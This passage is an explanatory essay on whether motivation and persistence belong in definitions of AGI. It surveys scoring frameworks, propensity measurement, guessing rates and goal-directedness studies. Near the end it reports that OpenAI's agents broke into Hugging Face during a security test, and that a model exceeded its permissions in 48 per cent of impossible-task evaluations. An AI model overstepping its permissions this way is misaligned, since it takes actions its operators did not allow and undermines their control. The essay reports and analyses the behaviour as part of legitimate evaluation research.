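Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. Induction, for example, is worth four points. Graders use two private sets of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people find the missing piece of a pattern, and compare the system's average percentile with a human population. A system gets no points below the 50th percentile, one point from the 50th up to the 90th, and two points at the 90th or above. Graders do this twice, once with the patterns described in words and once with images.

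Other abilities have a pass mark. A system gets both points for science if it would earn the top grade in American advanced high-school courses in any two of physics, chemistry and biology, so it could get both points without knowing any biology. But it gets no points for visual reasoning unless it is proficient at every kind of task in that group. GPT-5's score of 57 per cent is therefore its share of the points, and doesn't mean that it could do 57 per cent of what an educated adult can.

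The framework lists tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for companies to train a model on the answers, but two graders could reach different totals.

The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. It includes scoring at the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, and full marks in mathematics require multivariate calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered every area they test, not a typical college graduate.

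In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for models released that year. In 2025 they had thought a score of 100 per cent unlikely within a year, but without newer scores it is hard to say how close later systems came.

Critics have focused on how the framework combines the ten domains. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that a simple average lets strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. Fourati instead raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, low scores count for more. A system with scores of 90 and 10 in two domains gets 50 when *p* is 1, 30 when *p* is 0 (a limiting case, the geometric mean) and 18 when *p* is −1.

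Averaged over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, GPT-5's score falls to 24 per cent and GPT-4's to 7. (Fourati worked from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than in the current version.) A score of zero in any domain would make the result zero whenever *p* is 0 or less, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the averages depend partly on which number is used.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. The paper also objects to testing each ability only once, because a system that does well today might do badly on similar problems tomorrow. Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything could count as generally intelligent. But the paper's illustrative alternative weights would raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64 per cent, partly because they give long-term memory storage only 7 per cent of the total.

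Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism, warning that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a form of amnesia. They recommended reporting all ten scores along with the total. They weighted the domains equally because abilities that predict general performance in people may not do so in AI systems. Both critics keep the same ten domains, and changing how the scores are averaged cannot add a trait that none of the domains measures.

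### Stated and unstated exclusions

Hendrycks and colleagues explain much of what they left out. They excluded motor skills and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of a system's limbs and sensors. They excluded specialised know-how with economic value because they wanted to set a standard of human-level ability rather than forecast automation. They point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. They also list some limitations, including that their examples are in English and reflect particular cultures, that the knowledge tests cover only some subjects, and that other weights would be reasonable.

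"A Definition of AGI" doesn't mention motivation when it describes its scope or lists its limitations. Readers can't tell whether its authors considered drive and persistence and rejected them, or never discussed them. McGrew, one of the authors, knew the case for taking motivation seriously.

The appendices, which describe the tests in detail, use the word "motivation" only for the motives of characters in stories and films that the system has to remember. Some other tests concern what people want. To show "theory of mind", a system has to work out what someone else believes, intends or desires. In a test of fluency, it has 60 seconds to list ways of getting a reluctant child to go to school. A system could do well on all of these tests by using information about motives, without having any itself.

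Motivation wasn't on the original list of abilities because the list was based on CHC theory. That doesn't fully explain why it wasn't added, since Hendrycks and colleagues did go beyond the usual tests of human abilities. They included generating images and short videos because they considered this kind of ability critical to general intelligence today, even though people usually need tools to produce complicated images.

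Applying the tests to machines also removes an indirect influence of motivation. Ackerman argued that an adult's score for general knowledge depends partly on what the person cared enough to learn. Developers choose the training material that an AI model's score depends on.

The authors come closest to discussing drive when they define "Self-Sustaining AI", one of several related concepts, as an AI that can "autonomously operate indefinitely, acquire resources, and defend its existence". They list it separately from AGI and note that such types of AI could arrive before or after it. But the concept still concerns what a system can do, and a system that could acquire resources might never try to.

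### The items closest to motivation

Planning is worth one point, which GPT-5 earned. In one example, the system has to plan a 14-day trip with four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik. The traveler has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and only some pairs of cities have direct flights. The solution is to visit Reykjavik, London and Bucharest in that order, counting each travel day for both cities.

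Planning a trip takes reasoning, but the tester supplies the goal. In Heckhausen and Gollwitzer's account of the path from wish to action, the system is tested only on the second phase, planning. It doesn't have to decide whether the trip is worth taking or keep looking for flights after the first three websites crash.

Adaptation, also worth one point, tests whether a system abandons a method that has stopped working. The system sorts cards by a rule that it has to infer from feedback, and the rule changes without warning. It earns the point if it makes fewer than 15 errors, which GPT-5 did not do. Sticking to the old rule for too long causes errors, so the test penalises one kind of persistence. It does not measure whether a system would keep trying to solve a problem that is hard for it.

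"Personalization adherence" looks more like a test of what a system usually does. For example, a user tells the system to sign formal emails with "Best" and emails to a partner with "Love". After a week's worth of other experiences, the grader checks whether it still does so without a reminder. The authors classify this as associative memory, and a system can fail by forgetting. But a system that could repeat the instruction when asked and still signed every email with "Best" would also lose the point, although its memory was intact. The test therefore depends partly on a system's tendency to act on what it remembers, although the preference it acts on is the user's.

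Avoiding made-up answers, or hallucinations, is worth four points. Graders ask trick questions, such as what strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, which never took place. The system must also have a hallucination rate below 5 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, without searching the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues count avoiding hallucinations as precision in retrieving memories, but it also depends on whether a system withholds an answer when it has nothing reliable to retrieve.

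Suppose two systems can each retrieve the answers to the same 60 questions out of 100. The first replies "I don't know" to the other 40, while the second guesses and gets them all wrong. The second makes 40 more errors despite having the same stored knowledge. It may be unable to tell which answers are guesses, which would be a cognitive weakness. Or it may be able to tell and guess anyway, much as Sam did with the virus problem. The score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

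A system that refused to answer anything would also stay below 5 per cent. Graders could still deny it the points, because Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat such thresholds as necessary but not sufficient. One point for reading long documents similarly requires a system to recognise when the text doesn't contain the answer. Including personalization adherence, six of the 100 points depend noticeably on a system's tendencies, although the framework counts them under memory and reading.

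Tendencies can also affect the speed scores. Stanovich treats how long people think before answering as a disposition. GPT-5 often took a long time in its "thinking" mode, and any unnecessary thinking about simple tasks counts toward the time limits. A system that thinks carefully about everything could therefore get a lower speed score even if it could have answered immediately.

### Google DeepMind's broader list

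*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026, comes closer to including conation. Burnell and colleagues thought that existing efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, did not cover all of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. They drew on psychologists' theories of intelligence, and also on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought. Researchers who use these methods study attention and self-control directly, whereas CHC theory came mainly from correlations between test scores.

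Their taxonomy has ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. Executive functions are the abilities that regulate thought and action in pursuit of a goal. The table compares the two frameworks in each of the four phases between a wish and its outcome.

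| Phase | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a goal | – | Goal setting, resolving conflicts between goals |
| Planning | Planning (1 point) | Planning |
| Acting and keeping at it | – | Goal maintenance, sustained attention, inhibitory control |
| Checking the result | Adaptation (1 point) | Error monitoring, error correction |

Several of these abilities resemble what Snow called volition. Inhibitory control, for example, includes suppressing a habitual response in favour of one that suits the goal, as Ruth does when she leaves her phone alone and returns to her problem set. Burnell and colleagues also include prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something at the right moment, such as to buy milk on reaching the shop.

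But they define goal setting in a single sentence, as the "ability to set and maintain goals to organize and direct action". A tester could check this by giving a system a dataset and asking it what would be worth finding out. A system that chose sensible goals when asked would pass, even if it never set itself a goal otherwise. The man who spends every day on the sofa would also pass, provided that he agreed to take the test. The ability to set goals is closer to conation than anything in the CHC-based definition, but having that ability is different from wanting something.

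The taxonomy also separates memory and confidence calibration, which Hendrycks and colleagues combine in their hallucination score. Memory covers what a system can retrieve, and confidence calibration, a part of metacognition, covers how accurately it estimates its chance of being right. A well-calibrated system could still answer when its estimate was low, so how it tends to use the estimate is a third question.

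Burnell and colleagues put questions of that kind outside their taxonomy, under "system propensities". These include how willing a system is to take risks, how well it is aligned with human values, how it usually solves problems and how it treats people. They consider propensities critical to study when deciding whether to deploy a system, but say that a full account is beyond the scope of their paper. Their separation of propensities from abilities is close to Cronbach's distinction between typical and maximal performance. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they say that they omit propensities, but their reason is practical, and they don't argue that propensities lie outside intelligence.

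They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. They would then report the percentage of people each system outperforms on each faculty, without combining the faculties into a single score. Their paper profiles only imaginary systems, so it has no results to compare with GPT-5's 57 per cent. They also report large gaps in the tests available for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

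Human motivation could affect these comparisons even if nobody measures motivation in the AI systems. The protocol gives people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools, but doesn't specify how to ensure that people try hard. In the experiment by Gneezy and colleagues, payment raised American students' scores by about 0.2 standard deviations. If the people in a comparison sample underperformed by that much, a system that matched the median motivated person would score at about the 58th percentile instead of the 50th.

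### Maximal capacity and supplied goals

Hendrycks and colleagues give no reason for leaving motivation out, but two psychologists had offered one the year before. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) defined human intelligence as the "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perception and cognition. They defined artificial intelligence the same way, but with computational algorithms in place of perception and cognition. Gilles Gignac had also worked with Timothy Bates on the experiments in which effort made little difference to adults' test scores.

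Gignac and Szodorai use "maximal" deliberately to exclude motivation. They point out that people with high test scores may not use their ability much in daily life, and they attribute this to motivational factors such as need for cognition. As evidence, they cite one study that found a correlation of only about 0.45 between intelligence and typical intellectual engagement, so each accounts for about 20 per cent of the variance in the other. The meta-analysis of engagement and intelligence found lower correlations, which support their point more strongly.

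Their definition mentions a goal but not its source. In a footnote about AI, they explain that human programmers set a system's goals. A chess program has the goal of winning only in the sense that someone programmed it to win, not that it wants to. A person taking an intelligence test is in a similar position, because the examiner decides what counts as success. Both definitions therefore concern how well a person or system pursues a goal, whoever chose it.

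Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, Gignac and Szodorai include the word "novel" in their definition. They distinguish intelligence from achievement and expertise, which come from training on familiar kinds of task. On that view, much of Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score measures achievement. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics accounted for 18 of GPT-4's 27 points and 29 of GPT-5's 57.

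They also have a different concept of AGI, which they describe as reflecting the variance shared by AI systems' performances on different tests, much as *g* does for people. As with people, a factor for persistence could appear only if some of the tests measured it.

### Whether performance on request is enough

The CHC-based definition doesn't specify whether a system that does tasks only when asked can count as AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026) identified this gap in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, which assesses how well several definitions of AGI could settle public disputes about whether AGI has arrived. The paper rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria, one of which is whether it makes clear if an AGI must set its own goals. A definition can rate equally well on this criterion whether it requires autonomy or accepts prompted performance, as long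 as its position is clear.

Aguilera Briones rated the CHC-based definition high for being testable, broad and clear about its human standard, but only partial on autonomy. Aguilera Briones thought readers could infer from the definition's structure that an AGI need not act autonomously, but that the paper should have stated this. *Levels of AGI*, an earlier Google DeepMind framework, was rated high on autonomy because it grades autonomy separately from ability. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems", but was rated only partial because it gives no way to check whether a system is autonomous enough.

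One person made all these ratings, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that nobody has tested whether others would agree. But this omission is easy to confirm because the definition doesn't mention prompting or autonomy.

Hendrycks and colleagues equate a score of 100 per cent with AGI, and a system earns that score by completing their tasks, nearly all of which begin with a request. Where they want unprompted behaviour, as with personalization adherence, they ask for it explicitly. Under these scoring rules, a system that did everything on the list when asked, and otherwise did nothing, would qualify as an AGI. The word "can" in the definition also suggests that ability is enough.

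Stating this openly would settle whether an AGI has to choose its own goals, but not how persistently it has to pursue them. A system that chose its own goals might drop each one at the first difficulty, while another that took every goal from its users might work on each for weeks. The second would be less autonomous but more persistent, and both could get the same AGI score.

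## Measuring what AI systems tend to do apart from what they can do

Google DeepMind's framework leaves out propensities, meaning what AI systems tend to do. This makes sense only if testers can measure propensities and abilities separately, which is difficult because both affect whether a system succeeds. For example, a system that can calculate the odds of a bet may still make a bad bet because it tends to gamble.

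Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, proposed a mathematical way to tell the two apart. More ability never makes a system do worse, so its chance of success rises steadily with ability. But a system can fail by having too much of a propensity as well as too little, so success is most likely within an "ideal band". (Stanovich had made a similar point about people's thinking dispositions.)

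### The two formulas

The formula for abilities comes from item response theory, a standard method in psychological testing. It gives the probability *P* that a system gets a question right:

*P* = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

- θ (theta) is the system's ability.
- *b* is the difficulty of the question, on the same scale as ability.
- *a* is the slope, a positive number for how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty.
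- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability.

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 0.5, much as Ruth could repeat seven digits about half the time.

In the formula for propensities, θ is the system's level of the propensity, and each question has a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* instead of a single difficulty:

*P* = σ(*a*′(θ − *l*)) × σ(*a*′(*u* − θ)) ÷ [σ(*a*′*r*)]²

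- *r* is half the width of the band, (*u* − *l*) ÷ 2.
- *a*′ is an adjusted slope, *a* + e^(1/*r*) − 1, which is steeper for narrow bands.

The term containing *l* is close to zero when the system has far too little of the propensity, and the term containing *u* is close to zero when the system has far too much. Dividing by the last term makes the probability exactly 1 in the middle of the band, and the adjusted slope keeps the probability near 0.5 at the two limits.

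Romero-Alvarado and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the 50 per cent chance is the right answer. A system that is slightly too risk-averse takes the $10, and a reckless one tries for the $500. The band for this question runs from −3 to 1 on a scale where higher numbers mean more risk aversion.

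The half-width *r* is therefore 2. With a base slope *a* of 1, the adjusted slope is 1 + e^0.5 − 1, or 1.65. For a system at the upper limit of 1, the two terms are σ(1.65 × 4) = 0.999 and σ(0) = 0.5, and the divisor is σ(1.65 × 2)² = 0.930. The system's probability of success is 0.999 × 0.5 ÷ 0.930, or 0.54. The table compares this curve with an ability curve that has a difficulty of −3 and a slope of 1.

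| Level (θ) | Success if θ is risk aversion | Success if θ is an ability |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The band depends on what the tester counts as success. Here success means choosing the option with the highest average payout, but someone who needs $10 for the bus home has a good reason to take a guaranteed $10.

Whether a bias leads to the wrong choice depends partly on how much is at stake. If a red pot contains $100 and a blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot contains $200, only a strong preference for red does. An unbiased system would get both questions right, but the second has a wider band, meaning that a wider range of preferences leads to the right choice.

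If the upper limit is infinite, the propensity formula becomes the ability formula, so an ability is a trait that a system can't have too much of. But a single question can't show that a trait has no upper limit. In one of the researchers' questions, the best choice is a guaranteed $500 rather than a 75 per cent chance of $515. Extreme caution does no harm there, so risk aversion looks like an ability. Its upper limit appears only in questions where the best choice is a gamble.

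### Shifting a propensity

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested ten models from six families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. None was among the leading models of 2026. The researchers measured four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to give opinions on things one doesn't know about.

The researchers wrote about 350 multiple-choice questions for each propensity and kept them easy, so that wrong answers would mostly reflect bias rather than lack of ability. GPT-4.1 estimated the band for each question. The researchers then calculated the propensity level that made a model's pattern of right and wrong answers most likely.

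To shift the propensities, the researchers gave each model instructions at seven levels, from −3 to +3. At +2 for risk aversion, for example, the model was told to choose the safer option unless the risky one was worth more than twice as much. For most combinations of model and propensity, the instructed and measured levels correlated at 0.9 or above.

This shows that the scale can detect a change in behaviour, but not that the models have lasting traits, because a model that follows instructions well will behave cautiously when told to.

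One result suggests that the scale sometimes fails to separate propensity from ability. Without instructions, the small model Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion, which is extremely risk-seeking. When the researchers told it to absolutely prefer the biggest possible gain, it scored only −0.27. Perhaps it often couldn't work out which option was worth most, and the formula counted its mistakes as risk-seeking.

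### Predicting success on other tasks

The researchers also tested whether propensities help predict performance on tasks that weren't designed to measure them. They used 360 questions about short texts. The texts didn't answer half of the questions, and the right response to those was to say so. For each question, GPT-4.1 rated how much it demanded of each of 18 abilities and estimated the band for each propensity. A statistical program then learned to predict which questions a model would get right.

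The predictions were judged by how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Across nine models, each at three levels of ultracrepidarianism, the average score was 0.676 with abilities alone and 0.694 with ultracrepidarianism added. Adding the other three propensities didn't improve it further, which is unsurprising because a preference for red, for example, has little bearing on reading a text.

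On six other benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams, propensities added almost nothing (0.0015) when the program had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks. When it predicted results on a benchmark it had never trained on, they added 0.019, and the predictions improved for 10 of 12 models.

These gains are small, and they are only indirect evidence that a propensity carries over from one task to another. The program used ratings of the questions and the model's results on other questions, but not the level of risk aversion or ultracrepidarianism that the researchers had measured for that model. A stronger test would measure a model's level on one set of tasks and use that number to predict its behaviour on another.

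### A larger battery, and what a tendency shows

In October 2026, a group including several of the same researchers released materials for measuring 28 propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes several traits that psychologists would call conative, among them intrinsic motivation, need for achievement and conscientiousness. The battery has 8,376 questions, but only 72 are about conscientiousness, and it has no separate scale for persistence.

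GPT-4o wrote the questions and gave each an intended band. GPT-5.1 then estimated the bands without seeing the intended ones. Their bands matched exactly on 30.5 per cent of questions and were within one level at both ends on 83.2 per cent. This is fairly loose agreement for a seven-level scale. Both models also worked from the same written definitions, so they could make the same mistakes.

Romero and colleagues haven't yet used the battery to measure any AI system. They also acknowledge that some traits researchers might add could turn out to be abilities.

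Even a good measurement of traits such as risk aversion wouldn't show that an AI system wants anything. A bank clerk who follows a rule against risky loans looks risk-averse at work, whatever she does with her own money. A model may likewise only be following instructions. If it has no instructions, its tendency could still come from patterns in its training text.

The names of the scales can make the scores seem to measure feelings. A high score for "need for achievement" would mean that a system often chose the option that met a standard of excellence, not that it felt a need to. Romero and colleagues warn that applying human measures to AI can suggest misleading explanations of what causes its behaviour. They also say nobody has shown whether psychologists' distinction between needing achievement and valuing it applies to AI systems.

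### Guessing when the answer is unknown

The clearest measurements of a tendency in leading models come from Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the firm calculates the share that it answered wrongly instead of partially or not at all. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but it is easier to think of as a guessing rate.

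OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a guessing rate of 59 per cent in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate among leading models, at 4 per cent, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

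| Model | Questions answered correctly | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Second only to Claude Fable 5.2 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 65% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Below about 49% | 4% |

The percentages of correct answers follow from the guessing rates and the firm's net scores, which are the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. If Claude Opus 5.5 got 65 per cent right and guessed on half of the remaining 35, its net score would be 65 − 17.5 = 47.5, and the published score is 48. Gemini 4 Argon must have got less than about 49 per cent right, or its net score would have been among the top three.

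In this table, the models that know more also guess more. But a model can improve in both respects at once. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a guessing rate of 51 per cent, compared with 92 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and also got 4 percentage points more of the questions right. So a high guessing rate isn't the price of knowing a lot. (The firm later removed questions that had become too easy, so the 51 per cent isn't strictly comparable with the rates in the table.)

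The two columns still aren't independent, because a model that withholds an answer loses the chance to be right. Suppose a system takes a test of 100 questions. It is certain of 50 answers, has a 70 per cent chance of being right on another 20, and a 20 per cent chance on the last 30. Its results depend on when it chooses to answer:

| What it answers | Right | Wrong | Net score | Guessing rate |
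|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what it is certain of | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% |
| Also the 20 likely answers | 64 | 6 | 58 | 17% |
| Everything | 70 | 30 | 40 | 100% |

The system has the same knowledge in every row, but the number of right answers ranges from 50 to 70. Gemini 4 Argon may therefore know more than its score shows. Testers could check by giving each model the test twice, once requiring an answer to every question and once allowing "I don't know". The first score would be closer to what the model can do, and the difference between the two scores would show how it tends to respond when unsure.

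This example also shows a weakness in using the shape of the curve to separate abilities from propensities. The same trait in the same system can look like either one, depending on the scoring. If only right answers count, willingness to answer always helps, so it looks like an ability, but if wrong answers lose a point, there is an ideal amount of it, so it looks like a propensity.

### Effort and persistence

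Researchers can only encourage or pay people to try harder, but many AI models have an effort setting that the user chooses. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's results on the firm's Intelligence Index at five of these settings. The index combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The amount of text is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

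| Effort setting | Index score | Minutes per task | Tokens produced (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 |

On Carroll's definition, effort is a condition of the test, and the model's ability is what it achieves at the most favourable setting. Its maximal score would then be 57, and its typical score would be 52, because the default setting is medium. By the shape criterion, effort looks like an ability, since the score never falls as effort rises, but it would be odd to say that a user makes the model more able by changing a setting.

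A model doesn't always score best at its highest effort setting. On a test of reasoning about long professional documents, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4 per cent at high effort but only 28.0 per cent at extra high, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). This is one model on one test, and the difference could be partly due to chance. Testers who want to measure ability should still try several settings.

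Moving GPT-6 Astra from high to maximum effort raises its score by 2 points but more than doubles the time per task. Maximum effort would often take too long for a user who needs an answer within ten minutes.

Persistence differs from an effort setting in that it is whether a system keeps going when a task proves difficult. The evidence on it is less direct. Artificial Analysis found that on realistic work tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-6 Astra took an average of 24 turns, or rounds of work, per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took 45. GPT-6 Astra's rating was about 45 points lower, which on the usual scale for such ratings means that judges would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol's work about 56 per cent of the time.

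GPT-6 Astra may have stopped too soon, but fewer steps can also mean that a system works efficiently. On coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor with a third of the tokens. Because the two models differ in many other ways, researchers who want to distinguish stopping early from efficiency would have to vary the persistence of a single model, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did with risk aversion.

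Such an experiment would also need tasks that nobody can complete. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. The company then built an evaluation to see whether models would exceed their permissions when facing difficult or impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases when tested without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

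On an impossible task, more persistence can't lead to success, and it gives a system more opportunities to do something it shouldn't. So more persistence seems to be better only up to a point if a test includes such tasks or counts the harm done along the way. But the rate of overstepping doesn't measure persistence, because a system that gave up at once and one that worked for hours within its permissions would both score 0 per cent on OpenAI's evaluation. To tell them apart, testers would also have to record when each system stopped and whether it could have finished the task.

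## Arguments for and against leaving motivation out of a definition of AGI

Even if testers could measure an AI system's persistence accurately, they would still have to decide whether it should count towards AGI. The case for leaving it out, along with the rest of motivation, has three premises:

1. A definition of AGI should describe what a system can do.
2. Motivation affects whether a system acts and what it aims for, but not what it can do.
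3. Testers can assess ability and motivation separately.

If all three are true, a definition can leave motivation out without missing any ability, and anyone interested in motivation can measure it separately.

### Ability or effectiveness

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that a definition should describe what a system can do. In their view, a system that demonstrably can do the required tasks is an AGI, whether or not anyone uses it. Otherwise, a law that kept AI out of hospitals could stop a system from being an AGI, even though it could still diagnose patients as well as before.

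But a law is outside the system, whereas a tendency to give up is part of it. Wechsler defined intelligence partly as dealing effectively with one's environment, so for him someone who reasons well but gives up easily lacks part of intelligence. The same objection applies to AI. People who hear that AGI has arrived probably expect it to do a person's work, not just to be able to.

The best reply is that a single score for ability and motivation would be less useful than two separate ones, because, as with Wechsler's scales, nobody could tell from the total how much each had contributed. A company might fix a lack of persistence by changing a system's instructions, but would need a better model to fix a lack of ability. A definition used for testing works better if it separates ability from motivation and its users know that it is narrow, though Wechsler's broader concept of intelligence isn't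 wrong.

A definition of AGI based on what a system can do has to specify effort, even if it leaves motivation out. Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase such as "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what "conditions of access and effort". GPT-6 Astra's score on one index ranged from 43 to 57 depending on its effort setting. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which the system decides how long to think, so its score of 57 per cent may understate what it could do.

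### Tasks that nobody has specified

Suppose Ruth now works for a polling company. While preparing a chart, she notices that the replies from one town are almost identical and suspects that the interviewer made them up. If her manager had asked her whether those replies were genuine, he would already have done the hardest part, which is noticing that they might not be. A test that specifies every task can't measure this kind of initiative, which seems to be an ability but also seems to depend on Ruth caring about the results.

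Some definitions of AGI include something like motivation. Burnell and colleagues quote a 2007 book, the first titled "Artificial General Intelligence", which required AGI systems to have "autonomous self-control". Ross Dawson's *Humans plus AI Mapping Intelligence* (2023) quotes a definition by the AI developer Peter Voss that requires a system to acquire knowledge autonomously and improve its own abilities through self-directed learning. The Transmitter warns that developers can't just combine modules for perception, planning and action and expect robust goal-directed behaviour to emerge. This warning is about how to build such systems and leaves open whether a system without goal-directed behaviour would be less intelligent.

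Defenders of the omission can reply that testers don't have to specify every task so narrowly. They could hide 20 errors in a set of survey data and give a system broader or narrower instructions. Two systems might get these (invented) results:

| Instruction | Errors system A finds | Errors system B finds |
|---|---|---|
| Look after this data for a month | 4 | 4 |
| Check this data for errors | 18 | 5 |
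| Check whether these particular replies are genuine | 19 | 18 |

System A can find errors but doesn't look for them unless told to. System B doesn't find most of them even when it looks, so it lacks an ability that Ruth has. Initiative therefore includes an ability, noticing what needs doing, and a tendency, starting to look without being told.

This reply keeps motivation out of the definition only if the definition includes broad assignments that test noticing. Nearly all of Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks begin with a specific request, so systems A and B could get the same score.

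### Abilities that a system doesn't use

Stanovich's work raises a problem for the claim that testers can assess ability and motivation separately. For example, a person may be able to work out how likely it is that someone has a virus, but accept the first answer that comes to mind. An examiner can show that the person has the ability by telling them to think again. It is harder to know what would show that an AI system has an ability it didn't use.

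*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) proposes that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The idea that people can do whatever they would succeed in doing if they tried goes back to David Hume. It faces a well-known difficulty called the Lehrer–Chisholm objection, which *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) tries to explain. Someone terrified of spiders would succeed in picking one up if she tried, because it takes no skill. But if her fear stops her from trying, it seems wrong to say she can do it.

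An AI system could be in a similar position. Suppose it would finish a six-week project if it kept working, but no instruction, setting or reward gets it to work for more than a day. Saying that it "can" finish the project would then be misleading. A practical solution is to count as ability whatever testers can get a system to do by reasonable means, and nothing else. A failure to persist that nothing can cure would then count as inability, while Sam's carelessness would not, because a warning cures it. This is close to Carroll's definition, with "favourable conditions" limited to those that somebody can bring about.

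### Measuring how much of its ability a system uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure separately how much of its ability a model uses. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as follows:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

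In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from three, four or five. The model wasn't given the blocks' heights, but could measure each block as often as it liked. Each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. For a block 8 cm high, one measurement would typically be off by 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 measurements by 0.2 cm.

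The researchers first had each model estimate a block's height as a separate task. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated equally well during the larger task. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.2 cm, and its simulated towers average 16.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or 0.67. A model that estimates heights poorly can still score the full 1 if it fully uses the ability it has.

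In spring 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since replaced by newer models. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without taking any.

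The results also showed that goal-directedness differs from success. In a task that required planning and then building two towers of similar height, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used nearly all of their abilities. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers when that was its only task, yet did no better than the other models on the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait, at least in tasks with blocks.

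But a low score could also reflect a lack of ability. Combining several small jobs into a larger one takes planning and coordination, which the small jobs don't test. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always understood how to approach the larger task, though in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Developers may also have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that stopped measuring early could have been pursuing another goal.

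Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much worse than it could have with full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues call this shortfall a lack of goal-directedness. Under the practical solution above, the shortfall would count as a lack of ability if no instruction could remove it. One way to test this further would be to tell the model to measure every block ten times.

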